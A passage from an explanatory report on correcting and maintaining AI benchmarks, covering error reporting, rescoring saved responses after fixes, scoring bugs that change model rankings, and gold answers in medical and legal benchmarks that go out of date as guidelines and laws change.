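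Twelve reviewers, mainly doctors and medical students, each looked at some of 117 HealthBench responses altered to contain an error. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed most firmly about wrong doses and thresholds, such as a blood pressure target, and those were among the errors that rubrics missed most often. The errors were artificial, so the study does not show how often models make them in practice.

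Criteria written for a particular question worked better than general ones such as "the response is accurate". Reviewers can therefore improve a rubric by asking which number or instruction would do the most harm if it were wrong, and adding a criterion that states the correct one, but they cannot foresee every error. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in a response against search results. On pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original responses. For now, a clinician should read a sample of the highest-scoring responses before anyone treats a rubric score as evidence of safety.

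### Correcting an item after release

Users will find errors that the reviewers missed, so a released benchmark needs a public place to report them. Each error report should name the item and cite a source, and the organizer should commit to answering within a stated time. This works only for published items. Epstein keeps 112 of AusClinBench's 142 questions private, and the rheumatic fever item was one of the 30 public ones. For private items, the organizer has to give independent experts access and pay them to check the items.

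Error reports will also be one-sided, because a model's developer has an incentive to report a wrong gold answer only when it lowers the model's score. If the organizer acts only on complaints, corrections will mostly raise scores. Experts should therefore also recheck some items that every model passes.

An expert who neither wrote nor approved the item should check each error report against the source, without knowing which models would gain from a correction. If the report is right, that expert should also check other items that rely on the same source. The organizer then publishes a new version number and a log entry with the old and new gold answers, the reason, the source and the date.

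AusClinBench's release table is a good example of how to document changes to a benchmark. It lists six releases with the date, the change and the number of models tested. It also includes a warning that two of the releases changed the scoring of some items, so scores from before and after them are not comparable. Two others only added models, so earlier scores remain valid.

### When old responses can be rescored

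Xiao and Cai separate corrections by whether they change the model's input. If the question and its source material stay the same, the organizer can rescore saved responses with the corrected gold answer or scoring program. If the input changes, the model has to answer again.

| Change | What to do with old responses |
|---|---|
| New gold answer, same question | Rescore |
| Repaired scoring program | Rescore |
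| Reworded rubric criterion | Grade again with the same judge |
| Missing fact, date or document added to the question | Collect new responses |
| Answer options added to an open question | Collect new responses |
| Item removed | Rescore, and report the number of items before and after |

Each model had answered the rheumatic fever question once unaided and once with the text of the rule supplied. For the correction, Epstein rescored the unaided answers, which moved every model's score up or down by 0.7 points. The other 28 answers were unusable because the supplied text was the outdated rule, so Epstein now reports them as unmeasured.

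Publishing the old and new scores together lets readers see whether a conclusion depended on the error. In LegalBench's tax task, GPT6 Luna led Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B by one answer under the faulty scoring program. After the repair, Haiku came first and Luna came last, four answers behind Haiku. Each model answered each question only once, which is too little to establish a ranking, but the correction matters to anyone who chose Luna because it ranked first.

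The number of items behind each score also matters. On ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, the official scorer ignored questions where it found no readable answer. Gemma and Haiku scored almost the same, 58.0% and 58.6%, but Gemma's score covered only 232 of the 285 questions. When Xiao and Cai counted the missing answers as wrong, Gemma fell to 47.2% and Haiku stayed at 58.6%.

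Developers cannot rescore a model on a corrected benchmark from its published total alone. They need its original responses, so benchmark rules should require them to save every response with the model version and the date.

### Gold answers that expire

A gold answer that is correct at release can be wrong a year later. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) report that two years after they released NitiBench, their benchmark of Thai law, 2.3% of the citations in its main set of 3,729 questions no longer matched the law. The outdated citations include one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. Other collections have aged faster. According to *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026), a third of the legal answers in its collection now cite a law no longer in force.

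Including an as-of date in each question prevents much of the problem of outdated answers. In one Thai case, a woman died without a spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law did not list siblings among the heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. If a question asks whether the sister is entitled to the money and states the 2014 date, "no" remains correct, whereas without a date that answer became wrong in 2015.

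Few legal benchmarks record enough to handle changes in the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 and found that 44 cite statutes in their gold answers, but only 10 date every item and only 9 record which version of the statute applies. In finance, Sugiura and colleagues state the date in every prompt, for example "laws in force as of April 1, 2026 apply". Stating the date is also useful for accounting questions, because many leases that companies could keep off their balance sheets under international standards until 2019 must now appear on them.

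Some questions, such as those about converting methadone doses, have to name the guideline as well as the date. Ye and colleagues note that some American states seem to have kept the older federal conversion schedule after the federal guideline changed.

A change in the source is a reason to review an item, but the gold answer may still be correct. In NitiBench+, 759 questions rely on law that has since been amended. The rule changed for 428 of them. For the other 331, only the wording changed. For example, "the man and the woman" became "each spouse" in a section on dividing property after divorce. Models given the new text instead of the old scored lower on the questions where the rule had changed, but not on those where only the wording had.

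Each item also needs a review date based on how often its source changes. According to Huang and colleagues, the lung cancer guideline has four to six new versions a year and the liver cancer guideline one to three, so an annual review would suit neither. The reviewer has to reread the source and look for a newer one. AusClinBench's automatic check fetched each source again and confirmed that the quoted sentence was still there. It missed the rheumatic fever error, probably because a 2017 journal article keeps its wording after a new guideline replaces its advice.

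The dates need checking too. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of amounts and rates in Norwegian law, records when each value took effect and when it stopped applying. A final check of 40 items matched all 40 values and 38 of the start dates, but only 31 of the end dates.

When a rule changes after release, the new gold answer should apply only to responses collected after the change took effect. Epstein could rescore every model because the guideline had changed in 2020, years before the first test. If it had changed in August 2026, between two of the test runs, the models tested in July would have been right to give the old rule, and rescoring them would have marked correct answers wrong.
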